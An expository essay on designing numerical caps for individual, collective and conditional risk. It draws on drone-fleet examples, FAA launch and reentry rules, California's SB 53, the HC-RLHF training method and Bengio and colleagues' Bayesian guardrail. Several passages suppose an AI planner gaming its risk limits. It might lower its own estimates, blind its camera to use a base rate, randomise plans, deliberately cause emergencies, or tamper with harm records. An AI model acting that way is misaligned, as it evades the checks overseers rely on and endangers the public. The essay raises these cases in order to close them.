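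Congress asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, how it could address the risk from falling debris. The FAA's *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) relies on an analysis by The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research group. The analysis assumes that 12 large constellations proposed by March 2021 will be operating in 2035. In that scenario, if debris from SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites survives re-entry, about 28,000 dangerous fragments would reach the ground each year and injure or kill 0.6 people on average.

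Each satellite could still meet its own limit. Since 2001, a US government guideline has set the acceptable risk of a casualty at 1 in 10,000 per re-entry. At that level, 6,000 re-entries a year would produce the 0.6 expected casualties. The FAA noted that the Federal Communications Commission assessed constellations one spacecraft at a time and so did not account for cumulative risk. Ailor (2020) had already observed that nobody had discussed a yearly limit for re-entries from large constellations, although the limits used at test ranges offered some guidance.

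A yearly total would also raise questions about what to include. The rocket stage that carries 60 first-generation Starlink satellites into orbit may fall back to Earth too, and it weighs over 25 tons, while the satellites together weigh just over 17. The FAA concluded that a safety assessment has to cover both. The FAA would need new regulations to deal with the cumulative risk, and even those would not cover foreign companies' launches from other countries. If an operator launched part of its constellation outside the FAA's jurisdiction, the agency would authorise only the rest.

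The estimate of 0.6 is disputed. More than 85% of the predicted risk comes from Starlink launches, but SpaceX reports that its satellites burn up completely. The FAA wrote that, if so, the increase over today's risk is minimal. According to the broadcaster KTVZ, SpaceX called the claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate" in a letter that October. Even if SpaceX is right, a limit per spacecraft does not cap the total risk.

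### Single incidents and repeated messages

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, adds up harm over a narrower window, a single incident. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

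The definition may therefore leave out harm that is large in total but spread over many events. If a model helps 30 unconnected attackers who each kill two people, 60 people die, but no single attack comes near the threshold. In the drone example, a single-incident threshold could cover plan C, where one fault kills everyone in the city, but it would miss plan A's separate accidents, however many years they continued.

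The narrow scope seems deliberate. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's commentary, contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. A single disaster is also easier to recognise than a pattern of small harms, though the word "incident" raises the marksman's problem again. If one software fault brings down 60 drones in 60 streets on the same night, a lawyer could argue that this was one incident or that it was 60.

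A chatbot faces the opposite case, in which one decision repeats across many conversations. In its published constitution for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic asks the model to think of everyone who might send a given message. Suppose one sender in a million would use the answer to injure somebody. The risk in a single conversation is one in a million, but if a million people send the message, a policy of answering it has one expected casualty.

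Reasoning this way adds up risk over more acts without a shared record. The copies of the model don't need to draw on a common allowance of risk, because each can work out what happens if all of them give the same answer. But the total covers only one kind of message. A thousand different kinds, each with an acceptable total of 0.01 expected casualties, add up to ten expected casualties, and someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask for them in pieces that each look harmless.

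## Estimating the probabilities and checking the bound

The fleet's ledger keeps risk within the allowance only if its estimates are not too low. Every other bound depends on estimates too, so whoever writes the rule has to specify where the estimates come from and how confident the operator must be in them.

### Risk and confidence

A complete safety claim states both a limit on the risk and how confident we are that the limit holds. For example, we might be 95% confident that a drone flight has at most a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. More testing can raise that confidence without making any flight safer, and better batteries lower the risk even if nobody has tested them yet. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, therefore require both a minimum probability that the policy stays safe and a minimum confidence that it reaches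 that probability.

An auditor can be confident that a risk is within the cap and still assign an overall probability of harm above it. Suppose the cap is a one-in-a-million risk of injury per flight. She is 95% sure that the risk is at that level, but thinks there is a 5% chance that a design fault makes it one in a hundred. Her overall probability of an injury is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0005, which is 500 times the cap. Nearly all of it comes from the possible design fault.

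Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a confidence requirement to the training of language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, limits the average harm score of a model's answers, as Safe RLHF does, but it releases a model only after a test:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model to be as helpful as possible under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, so that it is likely to pass the test.
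3. Have the model answer the test prompts, and score each answer with a learned cost model.
4. Add a margin for chance to the average score, which gives an upper limit on the true average.
5. Return the model if this upper limit is within the permitted average. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The margin is *t* × *s*/√*m*, where *m* is the number of test prompts, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *t* comes from a standard statistical table and grows as the permitted error rate shrinks. For an error rate of 10% and a large test set, *t* is about 1.28. Suppose the permitted average is zero and a model averages −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 test prompts, the margin is about 0.1, so the upper limit is about −0.1 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is 0.203, so the upper limit is 0.003 and the same model fails.

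The test prompts have to be separate from the training prompts. Training favours whichever version of the model looks safest on the prompts it uses, and some of that apparent safety is luck.

An error rate of 10% means that the procedure returns a model with too high an average harm score at most 10% of the time. It doesn't mean that 10% of answers are harmful, or that 90% of users are safe. The guarantee also applies to a score, so if the cost model overlooks some kind of harm, testing on more prompts only makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

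The guarantee covers a single run of the procedure. If a developer produces 20 unsafe models and tests each one on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 88%.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, the method never returned an unsafe model. But every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials don't show whether the test can catch an unsafe one. The researchers also ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, once at each of five limits on the average harm score. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The extra caution did not make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times.

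### How many clean trials a cap needs

Thirty clean trials are only just enough to support an error rate of 10%. If each trial causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of *m* independent trials without harm is

(1 − *p*)ᵐ ≈ e^(−*mp*).

This falls to 5% when *mp* is about 3. After *m* clean trials, we can therefore rule out any risk above about 3/*m* with 95% confidence. For 30 trials, that is 10%.

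| Cap on the risk per trial | Clean trials needed | Time at 500,000 trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6 years |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 150 million | 300 years |
| 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 million years |

The last row is the population-scaled cap for a world of eight billion people. Even if every person on Earth counted as a separate trial each year, checking the cap would take 300 years without an injury.

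A fleet that only just meets its cap will nearly always fail such a test. If the risk is exactly one in a million per flight, the chance of three million clean flights is 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a fleet needs a true risk of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, roughly a thirtieth of the cap.

After an injury, an operator can still show that the fleet meets the cap, but needs more flights, 4.7 million with one injury and 6.3 million with two. The operator has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose the operator stops after three million flights if there were no injuries, but continues to 4.7 million if there was one. A fleet whose risk is exactly at the cap then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

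The test in HC-RLHF would be dangerous for rare injuries. If ten test flights hurt nobody, every score is zero, so the standard deviation and the upper limit are also zero, and the flights would seem to prove that the drones are perfectly safe. The test's guarantee assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when nearly every score is zero. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that works for any scores within a fixed range. But its bound is so loose that verifying a cap of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion flights without an injury, compared with three million by the calculation above.

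All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Under plan A, where accidents are separate, a city of a million people provides a million person-years of evidence every year, so three years without an injury are enough to show that a resident's average annual risk is below one in a million. Under plan C, one fault kills everybody or nobody, so each year counts as a single trial however many people live there, and checking the same risk would take three million years.

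### The hidden subgroup

Checking a cap on expected casualties requires evidence only about the average risk, since expected casualties are the average risk multiplied by the number of people. To check a per-person cap, testers also need evidence about how the risk varies from person to person. Suppose the per-person cap is 10⁻⁶, and one chatbot user in 1,000 bears a risk of 10⁻³ while the rest bear none, so the average risk is 10⁻⁶. If testers pick users at random and observe each of them once, the chance of harm in each trial is one in a million, the same as if all users shared the risk equally. No number of such trials can distinguish the two cases, even though some users in the first case bear a thousand times the cap.

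If the testers know who the vulnerable users are, they can collect three million clean trials from that group alone. If they don't know, they can still protect the group by pushing the average down, because

average risk ≥ group's share of the population × group's average risk.

To keep the risk below 10⁻⁶ in *every* possible group that makes up 1/1,000 of the population, the average risk must be at most 10⁻⁹, which takes three billion clean trials to check. To protect every resident of a city of a million to the same level, the average must be at most 10⁻¹². The expected number of casualties in the city is then at most 10⁻⁶, a ten-thousandth of the fleet's casualty cap.

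It is hard to do much better without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies predictions such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg". A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but always wrong for patients under 25. Earlier researchers had proved that a method can guarantee 95% accuracy for each individual patient, whatever the data are like, only if its predicted ranges are infinitely wide on average. A patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms may never have occurred before, so the data cannot rule out that she is an exception.

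Barber and colleagues therefore ask for less, such as 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. One way to guarantee this is to require 99.5% accuracy overall, by the same inequality as for the chatbot users. They prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to work for all groups and all kinds of data.

These theorems concern ranges of outcomes, but *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the average outcome among people with given features. If the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, that average is the individual risk. A guarantee for each person must therefore rest on an assumption, such as that people in similar situations run similar risks.

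A designer can also list the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues show that this works if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data, but each group then needs its own evidence. If the drone operator divides the city into 100 districts of 10,000 residents, checking a cap of one in a million a year takes 300 years without harm in each district. To be 95% sure that no unsafe district has passed, the operator needs 99.95% confidence in each, by the union bound, which takes 760 years. Even then, a district's average risk could be below the cap while one person, such as a night watchman, faces a risk above it.

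### One person, several probabilities

The value of *p*ᵢ also depends on what the person estimating it knows, and no amount of testing removes this difficulty. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer could look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or among those who also smoke, drink and exercise as he does. Each choice gives a different figure and leaves out something about Sam. If the insurer keeps adding details, the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left.

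In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. The drone planner has the same problem with a woman who lives under a flight path and jogs at dawn, because residents of her street and dawn joggers have different injury rates. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains why outcomes cannot show which rate is the person's true risk. It defines a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, and many different sets of individual risks are consistent with the same outcomes. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) follows Dawid in finding no conclusive basis for choosing between overlapping groups.

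This creates a loophole in a rule with a numerical cap. Suppose a drone's camera shows a woman on the landing pad, and the planner estimates that landing would carry a 10% risk of injuring her. If the planner had switched the camera off beforehand, it could have used only the base rate, which is one landing in 100,000 with somebody on the pad. It would then have assigned any particular woman a risk of at most one in a million, and the landing would have complied with the cap. The rule should therefore specify the information that every estimate has to use, including what the planner must look at before it acts.

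Requiring all possible information would go too far the other way. Dawid notes that with enough detail about a coin toss, the probability of heads might become 0 or 1. He concludes that individual risk makes sense only relative to a stated body of information, and that even then the right value is usually impossible to compute.

We can still compare a forecaster's probabilities with what happens. Forecasts are **calibrated** if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Dawid shows that this is a weak test. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated overall, but not on the odd days alone. Similarly, a risk estimate of one in a million for every chatbot user would pass an overall check if it were right on average, even if it were too low for vulnerable users. Only a separate check of those users would reveal the error.

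### Calculating the risk from a model

**Probabilistic model checking** calculates the risk from a model of how a drone behaves under a given policy, without waiting for accidents. The model lists the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. The risk is 1 in a state where the drone has hit someone and 0 once it has landed safely. In any other state, it is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

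Suppose a motor fails on one flight in 10,000. The policy then brings the drone down at a clear site 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the drone falls into a street, where it has a 0.2 probability of hitting someone. The risk after a motor failure is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the risk at take-off is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The operator can check the motor failure rate within a year, because 500,000 flights a year should produce about 50 failures. But the estimate is accurate only if the model is, and if the model leaves out a software fault that all the drones share, the calculation treats the probability of that fault as zero.

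When a model has too many states for an exact calculation, a checker can run a simulator many times instead. Belzner and Wirsing use this approach, which they call Bayesian model checking. A typical requirement is that, with at least a given probability, a safety condition holds in every state of an episode. The procedure first treats every possible probability of success as equally plausible. After each simulated episode, it records a success or a violation and updates these plausibilities. It stops once it is sufficiently probable that the policy meets the requirement, or that it fails.

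If none of *m* episodes violates the condition, the confidence that the risk is below ε is

1 − (1 − ε)^(*m*+1).

For a cap of one in a million, this reaches 95% after about three million episodes, the same number as before. But with such a strict cap and a required confidence of 95%, the procedure as written would reject every policy after the first episode, even if that episode was clean. Treating all risks between 0 and 1 as equally plausible means starting out almost certain that the risk is above one in a million. A designer would have to set a minimum number of episodes or start from different plausibilities.

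A computer can simulate three million flights without endangering anyone, but the resulting confidence applies only to the simulator, not to the real city. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the world works. Their method requires a starting model whose error has a known limit, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that limit.

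### When several models are plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how a guardrail can work when the correct theory of the world is unknown. The guardrail starts with a list of theories, each with a starting probability, or **prior**, and updates these to **posterior** probabilities as data come in. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any action the agent proposes, and the guardrail must either allow or block the action.

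The researchers compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates could understate the danger if the right member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is always safe, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action. The researchers derive two bounds that account for each theory's plausibility.

Both rely on a fact about the true theory. Its posterior probability can fall when the data are misleading, but it rarely falls very far. Let γ be the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, such as 5%. Then with probability at least 1 − γ, the posterior of the true theory never drops below γ times its prior. The weak bound follows in one step:

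true risk ≤ (largest value of posterior × risk among all theories) ÷ (γ × prior of the true theory).

The stronger bound ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction *f* of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If *f* is below γ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − γ the true theory is always kept. The true risk is then no higher than the highest risk under any kept theory.

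To see how the bounds differ, suppose the planner has three theories about a part that holds the drones' motors, each with a prior probability of one third.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| The part is sound | 0.90 | 10⁻⁷ |
| It weakens in the cold | 0.09 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| It is cracking | 0.01 | 10⁻³ |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 10⁻⁵, so a cap of one in a million forbids the flight. With γ = 0.05, the weak bound is 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.05 × ⅓) = 0.0006, which also forbids it. The stronger bound depends on *f*. At *f* = 0.05, it excludes the third theory and equals 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the flight is allowed. But the confidence is then below 85%, and the excluded theory accounts for nearly all of the average risk. At *f* = 0.005, the confidence can be almost 98.5%, the third theory is included, and the bound is one in a thousand, which forbids the flight.

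The guarantees require a finite or countable list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. To set *f*, the designer also needs a lower limit on that prior, without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally probable theories and γ = 0.05, *f* has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the guardrail has to account for very improbable theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simple game with ten possible actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features and earned a noisy reward, and the agent had to learn which features affected the reward. If a reward exceeded a set threshold, an explosion ended the game. The agent therefore had to seek high rewards while avoiding the highest, much as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

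With *f* close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With *f* close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, and sometimes worse on both rewards and explosions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when *f* was high. The experiment doesn't show that the stronger bound works better than the average.

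The researchers also tested a guardrail that was given the true theory. It still allowed frequent explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%, because 25 actions at 10% risk each carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The bound covers one decision at a time, so a designer still has to add up the risk across decisions.

Its harm event also either happens or doesn't, so it ignores the number of victims, as the any-harm bound does, and it doesn't record who is at risk. A designer can fix this because the stronger bound relies on keeping the true theory on the list. For any quantity, such as the expected casualties of a whole policy or the risk to its most exposed resident, the highest value among the remaining theories is then at least the true value.

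The order of the calculation matters. Suppose one theory gives each resident in half the city a risk of 10⁻⁶ and everyone else no risk, and another theory does the reverse. Expected casualties are 0.5 under either theory. If the designer takes the worst theory for each resident separately and then adds up the risks, she gets 1.

### Who should supply the estimates

A planner with a cap on estimated risk can earn more reward by lowering the estimate than by flying more safely. If it supplies its own estimates, halving them lets it make twice as many flights under the same casualty cap. The problem remains even if a separate program makes the estimates. If the program wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000 and the planner submits 10,000 unsafe plans, about ten will pass, and the planner will choose whichever of them delivers the most parcels. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem,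 because an agent may learn to find loopholes in the program that estimates its risk. A second estimate of the chosen plan helps if it uses data that played no part in choosing the plan, such as the separate test prompts in HC-RLHF.

An operator can't reliably infer what an agent believes about harm by watching its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the results of its actions in training. Even then, many models fit the same behaviour. In one of their examples, a medical AI's patients start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure. Two internal models can agree on everything seen in training but lead to opposite treatments for these patients. If the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, its past behaviour doesn't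 rule out any decision.

The same is true of harm measured against a baseline. In the earlier medical example, 80% of patients survive with Treatment 2 and 50% survive without treatment. Treatment 2 may kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, or it may kill 20% of patients, all of whom would have lived without it. An agent could believe either of these, or anything in between, and match every observed outcome. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour limits such beliefs to a range, although their printed formula must contain an error, since it gives the maximum harm when both options always succeed. An honest auditor with the same survival figures can only narrow the harm to the same range, so she also needs evidence about how the treatment works.

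The records behind the estimates also need protection. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, and a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the records is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, later data will tend to favour the theory about records, under which an unrecorded injury is not a harm.

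## Combining the bounds in one rule

Even with sound estimates, each bound allows some plan that another would stop. The obvious answer is to use several at once, as the American rules for rocket launches do.

### Three limits on a rocket launch

Under 14 CFR 450.101, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may begin a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 10⁻⁴ and no member of the public bears a casualty risk above 10⁻⁶. Both limits cover falling debris, toxic gas and blast. People who work at neighbouring launch operations have looser limits of 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties in total and a risk of 10⁻⁵ per person.

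Which of the two public limits is stricter depends on how many people the rocket endangers. If *n* people each bear a risk of 10⁻⁶, the expected total is *n* × 10⁻⁶, which reaches the collective limit of 10⁻⁴ when *n* is 100. With fewer than 100 equally exposed people, the individual limit is stricter. Ten islanders at 10⁻⁶ each add up to only 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the permitted total. With more than 100, the collective limit is stricter, and in a town of 100,000 it caps the average risk at 10⁻⁹. The drones' limits of 10⁻⁶ per person and 0.01 in total are equally strict at 10,000 people, the number that plan D exposes.

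Both limits can miss a rare disaster. Suppose a failure with a probability of one in a million would drop a fuel tank on a crowd and injure 100 people. It adds 10⁻⁴ to the expected total and gives each person in the crowd a risk of 10⁻⁶, so a launch with no other risk would comply. The regulation therefore also requires protection against "high consequence events", and one way to provide it is to limit **conditional expected casualties**, the average number of people harmed given that a specified failure has happened. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a guidance document, gives the formula

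*E*[casualties | failure] = expected casualties from the failure ÷ probability of the failure.

For the fuel tank, dividing expected casualties by the probability of the failure gives 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 100 expected casualties if the failure happens. The limit is 10⁻³ for each reasonably foreseeable failure mode, so the tank exceeds it by a factor of 100,000. Because the rule divides by the probability, the operator can't comply just by making the failure rarer.

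This limit is stricter than the one on the expected total unless the rocket fails more than one time in ten. If every failure mode is at the conditional limit and the rocket fails with probability *q*, the expected total is *q* × 10⁻³, and the limit on that total is 10⁻⁴. The FAA chose small aircraft as a comparison. Of their 12,644 fatal accidents between 1982 and 2019, 117 killed somebody on the ground, or about one in a hundred.

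An operator whose rocket exceeds 10⁻³ can either use flight abort, a system that ends the flight when the rocket strays, or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. As evidence that a rocket matches the record of small aircraft, which have about eight fatal accidents per million flights, the FAA would look for 87,000 flights without a failure, and that gives only 50% confidence. For 95% confidence, it would take about 375,000 flights.

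The FAA also lets the required reliability depend on how harmful a failure would be. Its limit is a line running from small aircraft, which cause 0.01 ground deaths per fatal accident, to airliners, which cause about one. Under this limit, a failure that is a hundred times as harmful need only be ten times as rare, whereas an industrial limit line with α = 1 would require it to be a hundred times as rare. An airliner on the FAA's line therefore causes ten times as many expected ground deaths per flight as a small aircraft on it. The FAA took the line's two endpoints from the safety records of aircraft that already fly over cities, so the line describes a risk that people live with and doesn't follow from any principle about large accidents.

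These criteria may change. In March 2026, the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry and government representatives set up by the FAA, published its *Recommendation Report*. It recommends that the FAA continually review its risk thresholds and the reasons for them, "regulating only to the extent that safety requires". It also recommends defining "high consequence event" and amending the rule to suit all licensed operations. In the meantime, the committee wants an immediate blanket waiver of the conditional limit for vehicles returning from space and those carried aloft by aircraft. The limits on individual and expected total risk would remain, but a failure like the falling fuel tank could pass them unless something replaced the conditional limit. The limit of 10⁻³ was still in the regulation in August 2026.

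### A planner that weighs risks on the road

Launch operators can check their limits long before a flight, while a driverless car has to balance risks as it drives. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several principles in a planner that repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths and estimate the risk that each path poses to each road user.
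2. Sort the paths into four validity levels. A path that exceeds the **maximum acceptable risk** cannot be in the top level.
3. Score the paths in the highest level that contains any.
4. Follow the path with the lowest score for one time step, then plan again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and the point of impact. By design, it excludes age and gender.

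The risk part of a path's score has four terms:

- **Total:** the average risk over all road users.
- **Equality:** the average difference between the risks of any two road users.
- **Worst case:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk to people who have helped to cause the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

The planner adds scores for travel time and comfort to these. The maximum acceptable risk is a separate cap. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time passing would save.

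Geisslinger and colleagues average over road users to keep the terms on the same scale in every scene, but this makes each person's risk count for less on a busy street. Suppose a path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.01 and nobody else any risk. The average is 0.005 with two road users in the scene and 0.0005 with twenty. The equality term also shrinks, from 0.01 to 0.001. Yet the cyclist is in just as much danger, and the value of the time saved stays the same. The worst-case term and the maximum acceptable risk don't have this weakness.

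The equality term can favour a path that makes one person worse off and nobody better off. With only the cyclist and a car passenger in the scene, and the passenger at no risk, the first two terms add up to 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 at equal weights. If the passenger's risk rises to 0.01, the same as the cyclist's, the sum falls to 0.01 + 0 = 0.01, which is a better score. The group penalty that Beckers and colleagues proposed has the same fault.

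The responsibility term as printed has a separate problem, because it is a sum while the first term is an average. With ten road users, a pedestrian's risk adds a tenth of its size to the average. If his responsibility is 0.5, the planner then subtracts half of his risk, so it favors plans that endanger him unless the other terms outweigh this. The researchers say they want to avoid that, and dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would fix it.

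They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes against a selfish planner, which considers only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower under the ethical one. But the harm that other road users suffered in simulated accidents was similar under both. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

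The simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test. They used equal weights as an example. They didn't propose a value for the maximum acceptable risk, and they think society should agree on one. The limit applies to each planned path separately, so a car could stay within it on every path while its total risk kept growing.

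In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) examine whose estimate of risk a planner should use. They point out that an automated car may calculate that it has room to overtake through another driver's blind spot, while that driver has no idea what the car will do. They compare planners that minimise the risk estimated from the car's perspective, the risk from other road users' perspectives, or the average of the two, which they call collective risk.

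Across 683 simulated scenes, 547 of them at T-junctions, the collective planner lowered the risk cost of every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the selfish planner. The car's own risk cost rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The planner that considered only other people's perspectives had the highest overall risk because it put the car in much more danger.

These percentages describe estimated risk, not injuries. The other road users again did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those users were about the car's movements. Their planner also weighs risk against following the route without capping it, so it guarantees nobody a particular level of safety. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the earlier planner for ignoring differences between road users in both uncertainty and crash severity. They are right about uncertainty, but the earlier harm formula does include both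 parties' masses and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately.

### One rule for the drones

In a weighted score, a large enough benefit can justify any risk, so the drone rule should use caps for the risks it is meant to rule out. Let *F* stand for a failure mode, such as the loss of a motor or a fault in the control link. The planner's policy must then satisfy three limits:

- *p*ᵢ ≤ 10⁻⁶ for every person *i*;
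- *E*[*N*] ≤ 0.01;
- *E*[*N* | *F*] ≤ 10 for every failure mode *F*.

The first two limits apply to a year's flying by all copies of the planner together, and a running budget enforces the total. The third applies to each failure, whenever it might happen. Its value of 10 is meant to prevent disasters while allowing ordinary crashes. The rocket limit of 10⁻³ is far stricter and would ground even a fleet that injured one person per hundred motor failures.

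| Plan | *E*[*N* \| *F*] | Limits it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Expected casualties |
| B | 1 | Per-person cap |
| C | 1,000,000 | Expected casualties, conditional casualties |
| D | 1 | None |
| E | 1,000,000 | Conditional casualties |

The failure in plans A, B and D is a drone hitting one person, and in plans C and E it is the fault that kills everyone in the city. Only plan D meets all three limits. Plan B would also pass without the per-person cap, plan A without the casualty cap, and plan E without the conditional limit. As before, adding an any-harm bound of 1% would not change the result.

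A planner that meets the caps has no reason under them to reduce risk further. Barrington proposes filtered maximization as a remedy for the same problem in moral theories. An agent first discards every act that carries too great an expected violation of its duties, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Any remaining risk of harm still counts against an act in that choice. In his example, Gary may drive to work if the chance of killing someone is below one in 10,000. A well-maintained car with a risk of one in a million and a self-driving car with a risk of one in 10 billion both pass. If the cars are otherwise the same, Gary has to take the self-driving one.

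The drone planner can do the same if its reward includes a penalty for harm. Suppose the penalty is a million parcels per expected casualty. One set of routes delivers 300,000 parcels with 0.01 expected casualties, and a slower set delivers 299,000 with 0.005. If both meet the caps, the first scores 290,000 and the second 294,000, so the planner delivers 1,000 fewer parcels to halve the expected casualties. Without the penalty, it would choose the first set.

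A planner that may randomise can still get around the first two limits. Suppose it draws a number at the start of the year, flies plan A with 1% probability, and otherwise grounds the fleet. Before the draw, each resident's risk is 10⁻⁸ and the expected total is 0.01, so the mixture complies although plan A does not. Barrington's filter allows similar reversals, and he acknowledges that it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change which is better. In the fleet example, the planner must reject plan A in favour of grounding, but it prefers a mixture of the two to grounding alone.

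Requiring the planner to meet the limits again after the draw solves this, as it did for the 10,000 watchmen. The conditional limit doesn't need this requirement, because if the planner flew plan E with a probability of only 1%, the fault would still kill a million people whenever it occurred.

### When nothing passes

Before take-off, the planner can always comply by keeping the drones on the ground. The launch regulation's limits also apply to the decision to begin a flight. But if a drone loses a motor in flight, every available landing site may exceed the per-person cap.

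Barrington leaves open what an agent should do when the filter removes every act, although he suggests that an agent with several ranks of duties could order the failed acts by the stage at which they dropped out. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner moves to the next validity level. Below the top level, it ignores travel time and comfort and considers only risk. The drone rule could use similar **fallback levels**:

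1. If any option meets all three limits, choose the one with the best score for parcels and safety.
2. If none does, ignore the parcels. Among the options that meet the conditional limit, choose the one with the fewest expected casualties.
3. If no option meets even the conditional limit, choose the one with the fewest expected casualties overall.

Suppose the failing drone can reach three places:

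| Landing site | Highest individual risk | Expected casualties | Casualties if the landing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park with one attendant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| River path with ten joggers | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Fuel depot near 150 residents | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 150 |

The fuel depot has a one-in-10,000 chance of an explosion that injures all 150 residents. It has the lowest individual risk and the fewest expected casualties, but it breaks the conditional limit. The planner so chooses the car park, accepting 0.005 more expected casualties to avoid a possible explosion. The attendant's risk is almost seven times a jogger's, so a designer who cared more about the most exposed person could have the planner minimise the highest individual risk at the second level. It would then choose the river path. Ethical theories disagree about this choice, so the designer has to make it before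 the motor fails.

Landing immediately is not always the safest fallback. The launch regulation requires operators to design flight abort so that ending a flight does not create more collective risk than continuing it. By the same reasoning, a drone over a crowded square should fly on to the river if it can probably get there.

The estimates before take-off have to include the risk of these emergencies. Otherwise, the planner could benefit from causing them. It might send drones out with nearly empty batteries to deliver more parcels, then use the fallback levels to bring them down wherever they ran out of power. Each landing would be the safest available at that moment, but the year's total risk could be far above the cap.

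### Redrawing the failure modes

A conditional figure depends on which event the analyst calls the failure. In the earlier motor example, the expected number of casualties is 0.01 if a motor fails, 0.2 if the drone then falls into a street, and 1 if it hits someone. All three figures are correct, but only the first would meet a limit of 0.1.

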